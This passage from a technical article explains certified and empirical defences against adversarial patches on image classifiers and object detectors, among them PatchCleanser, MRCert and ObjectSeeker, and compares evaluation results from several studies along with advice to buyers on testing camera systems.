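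The software therefore tests each minority answer with a second mask. For example, it keeps mask A in place and adds each mask in turn. Mask A covers the patch, so the answer stays "stop" as long as the classifier can recognise the sign under any two masks. The software accepts a minority answer if it stays the same under every second mask. If all the first answers agree, or no minority answer passes this test, the software returns the most common first answer.

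The defence cannot return a wrong answer, whatever the patch looks like. Mask A gives "stop", so a wrong answer cannot be unanimous. If the wrong answer is in the minority, it fails the second-mask test when the second mask is A. If it is in the majority, "stop" is in the minority, passes the test and is returned instead.

The proof requires only that the classifier label the clean image correctly under every pair of masks. Researchers check this on labelled test images and report the share that pass as certified accuracy. On the 1,000-class ImageNet dataset, Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal certified 62.1% of images against a square patch covering 2% of the picture. The defended classifier was 83.9% accurate on clean images, about one percentage point less than without the defence.

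The check needs the correct label and a clean image, so the 62.1% applies only to a test set. An operator cannot use that figure to determine whether the answer for a particular new image is safe.

The guarantee also depends heavily on what the classifier has to recognise. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) could certify only 1.7% to 4.8% of German road signs with normally trained classifiers. A single mask can hide the digits on a speed limit sign, which makes the signs for 30, 50 and 80 look alike. When they trained the classifiers on images covered by pairs of masks, certified accuracy rose to between 53.5% and 60.0%.

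With the defence running, that training lowered the better classifier's accuracy on clean images from 96.1% to 93.7%. The defence also takes a lot of computation. With 36 masks there are 36 × 37 / 2 = 666 single masks and pairs, so one image can require up to 666 runs of the classifier. Fewer masks would save time, but each would have to be larger and would hide more of the sign.

*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses only one round of masking and reports a certified accuracy of 75.5% on ImageNet for the same patch size. Its published proofs show that enough masks cover the patch, but not that the rule for choosing the label always picks the right one. The 75.5% is therefore less well supported than PatchCleanser's lower figure.

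### Certifying an image that may already carry a patch

*MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proves that an operator cannot certify every incoming image by repeating the two-mask check with the classifier's own answer in place of the correct label. If a patch has changed the answer, the mask that hides the patch restores the original one, so the answers disagree and the check fails.

MRCert looks for one mask that, once applied, leaves the model's answer the same under every combination of three more masks. The first mask hides the patch already in the image. The unchanged answer under the other three shows that one further patch could not change the result. The clean original also differs from the received image by one patch, so the guarantee extends to it.

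The table compares MRCert on ImageNet with *PatchCURE* (2023), a more efficient successor to PatchCleanser. The last column gives the share of images that MRCert could still certify after any single patch of the stated size.

| Patch size | Method | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Certified even after patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% of image | PatchCURE | 81.6% | 63.5% | impossible |
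| 0.5% of image | MRCert | 81.3% | 57.8% | 38.7% |
| 2% of image | PatchCURE | 81.4% | 53.4% | impossible |
| 2% of image | MRCert | 81.3% | 39.5% | 15.6% |

The extra guarantee lowers certified accuracy, especially for larger patches. In a test with real patches covering 2% of the image, PatchCURE returned the correct label for 62.2% of images but could certify none of them. MRCert was correct on 49.0% and certified 24.8%. An operator who can send doubtful images to a person may prefer MRCert, while one who must act on every answer may prefer PatchCURE.

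MRCert took 34 hours to certify ImageNet's 50,000 validation images on one graphics processor, or about 2.4 seconds each. Its guarantee assumes at most one patch, no larger than a size chosen in advance. The guarantee is only that a patch won't change the classifier's original answer, so an image can be certified even if the classifier mislabels it without a patch.

### Weaker guarantees for detectors

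For a single-label classifier, a proof only has to establish that the label stays the same. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends the masking argument to classifiers that give an image several labels. A detector also has to put a box in the right place, and existing guarantees of correct placement are much weaker.

*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) draws evenly spaced horizontal and vertical lines across the image. For each line, it runs the detector twice, hiding one side of the image and then the other. If the line misses the patch, one side is free of it, and the detector may still recognise part of the object there. ObjectSeeker then merges duplicate boxes and adds the remaining ones to the detector's normal output.

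The defence does not need to know the patch's size or shape when it runs, although the proof still has to specify them. What it guarantees is a box of the right class that covers more than a chosen share of the object:

share covered = area of overlap / area of the object

The 100 by 80 box from the earlier example covers 40% of the person, so it could satisfy the guarantee even though its IoU is too low to count as a correct detection. The guarantee applies only to hiding attacks, so a patch may still create false objects.

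Certified detectors also cover only some objects. DetectorGuard, the earlier one, certified only about 30% of the objects in one dataset and 10% in COCO, even when a small patch was far from the object. ObjectSeeker certified two to six times as many and lowered performance on clean images by about 1%. With 30 lines in each direction, as in the tests by Zheng and colleagues, it runs the detector 120 times on masked images and once on the original.

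In those tests, having a guarantee also came with lower ordinary performance. Against a T-SEA patch on YOLOv3, ObjectSeeker, which has a guarantee, reached an average precision of 69.2%, compared with 87.4% for NutNet, which has none. The patch's maker had not taken either defence into account, so the test did not measure the guarantee, which is ObjectSeeker's main advantage.

### Checks across time and sensors

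The defences described so far examine one image at a time. A complete system can also compare a detection with earlier frames or with data from another sensor. These checks rely on a patch being unable to produce the same error in every frame, or in two sensors at once.

A check across time predicts where an object should be from its recent movement and raises an alert if the detector suddenly loses it. The spatial memorisation in some cars offers similar protection for road signs. A check across sensors converts radar or thermal readings to the camera's view and looks for objects that only one of the sensors shows.

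Neither check has to change the detector's accuracy on single images, but both can cause delays and false alarms. Suppose a detector running at 20 frames a second misses a person without a patch in 10% of frames, independently. A rule that raises a flag after three missed frames in a row would produce about 65 false alarms an hour for that person. Waiting for six missed frames would reduce this to about one every 15 hours, but would add 0.15 seconds to the delay. Real misses come in clusters, for instance when someone walks behind a pillar, so the true number of false alarms would be higher.

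A check across time has no earlier detection to compare against if the patch works from the moment its wearer comes into view. A second sensor helps only if it measures something relevant. For example, radar can confirm an obstacle but can't detect the number on a speed limit sign. Attacks such as CDUPatch also target visible and infrared images together. Comparing two models on the same camera image is an even weaker defence if they share an image encoder, since one patch may fool both.

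It is hard to say how much protection these checks give in practice. Zheng and colleagues compared 11 defences, all of which work on single images, and Lyu and colleagues mention certified defences for video only as future work.

### Why one kind of test is not enough

Transferred patches are a realistic test of a defence because most outsiders cannot optimise against the defended system. A T-SEA patch made on an ordinary Faster R-CNN reduced that detector's average precision to 31.7%, but a version hardened with PBCAT kept 90.9%. With a natural-looking patch, also made on the ordinary detector, the figures were 54.4% and 86.3%. However, a patch made with full access to the hardened detector lowered its average precision to 77.6%, so testing only with transferred patches would overstate its robustness.

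For defences that find and mask the patch, the difference can be much larger. The next table compares two separate studies of Faster R-CNN. Zheng and colleagues used patches made without regard to the defence, while Li and colleagues optimised theirs against it.

| Defence | Patches made without regard to the defence | Patches optimised against it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | 37.3% |
| NAPGuard | 85.8% | 47.0% |
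| LGS | 80.6% | 24.1% |
| Jedi | 68.1% | 64.4% |
| SAC | 65.8% | 57.1% |

The studies used different patches and photographs, so the size of each drop is only a rough guide. The change in ranking is more informative. The two best defences in the first test were the two worst in the second, and LGS did worse than no defence. A buyer who relied on the first column alone would therefore choose the wrong product if an attacker might study the defence.

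The gap between the tests also depends on how the defence works. In their informed tests, Zheng and colleagues found that SAC was easy to bypass and PAD was not. They conclude that defences are sturdier if they rely on complex or random models, or on properties a patch needs to work. Part of that resistance may arise only because complicated systems are hard to optimise against, so a better evaluator might still succeed.

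An informed test can also make a defence look too strong if the optimisation fails to find a strong patch. Transferred patches provide a check, because they should do no more harm than a patch made with full knowledge of the defended detector. PBCAT passes this check on all three detectors. The hardened FCOS, for example, scored about 80% against patches from the other two hardened detectors and 58.0% against its own.

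Certified accuracy avoids the problem within its stated limits, because the proof covers every possible patch of a given size. It is a minimum, so actual accuracy may be much higher. The best road-sign classifier by Saxena and colleagues had a certified accuracy of 60.0% and was correct on 85.7% of images with patches made on the undefended model. Reporting both figures gives a range for how accurate the defence might be against a more capable attacker.

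### What defenders can do with open surrogates

Defenders can use the same open models as attackers. A buyer comparing camera systems can make patches on several open detectors, or take them from a published collection, and test every product on photographs from the intended site. The test should include clean images and plain patches of the same size. If a transferred patch hides many more people than a plain one, the product has a weakness that an outsider could find without access to the product.

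Passing this test is weaker evidence than failing it, since a patch made on the product itself would probably be stronger. For an important site, the buyer could require the supplier to give an independent laboratory confidential access to the model and its defence. The buyer should also ask which public model the developers started from and include it among the surrogates. They can keep the test images and rerun them after each software update.

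Patches made on surrogates can also be used to train defences. Zheng and colleagues used 11 open detectors to make 94 types of patch and pasted them into photographs to produce 94,000 images. They retrained three defences on some of these images and tested them against seven attacks. Average precision rose by a mean of 15.1 points.

The gain was only 9.6 points on the five attacks in the training collection, but 28.7 points on the two that were not, largely because the original defences had done so badly on those. SAC rose from 4.2% to 71.3% against one of the unfamiliar patterns, while another defence, Ad-YOLO, rose only from 18.3% to 22.4%. A varied collection can therefore help a defence against patches it was not trained on, but the developer still has to keep some attacks out of the training data to check whether it has helped.
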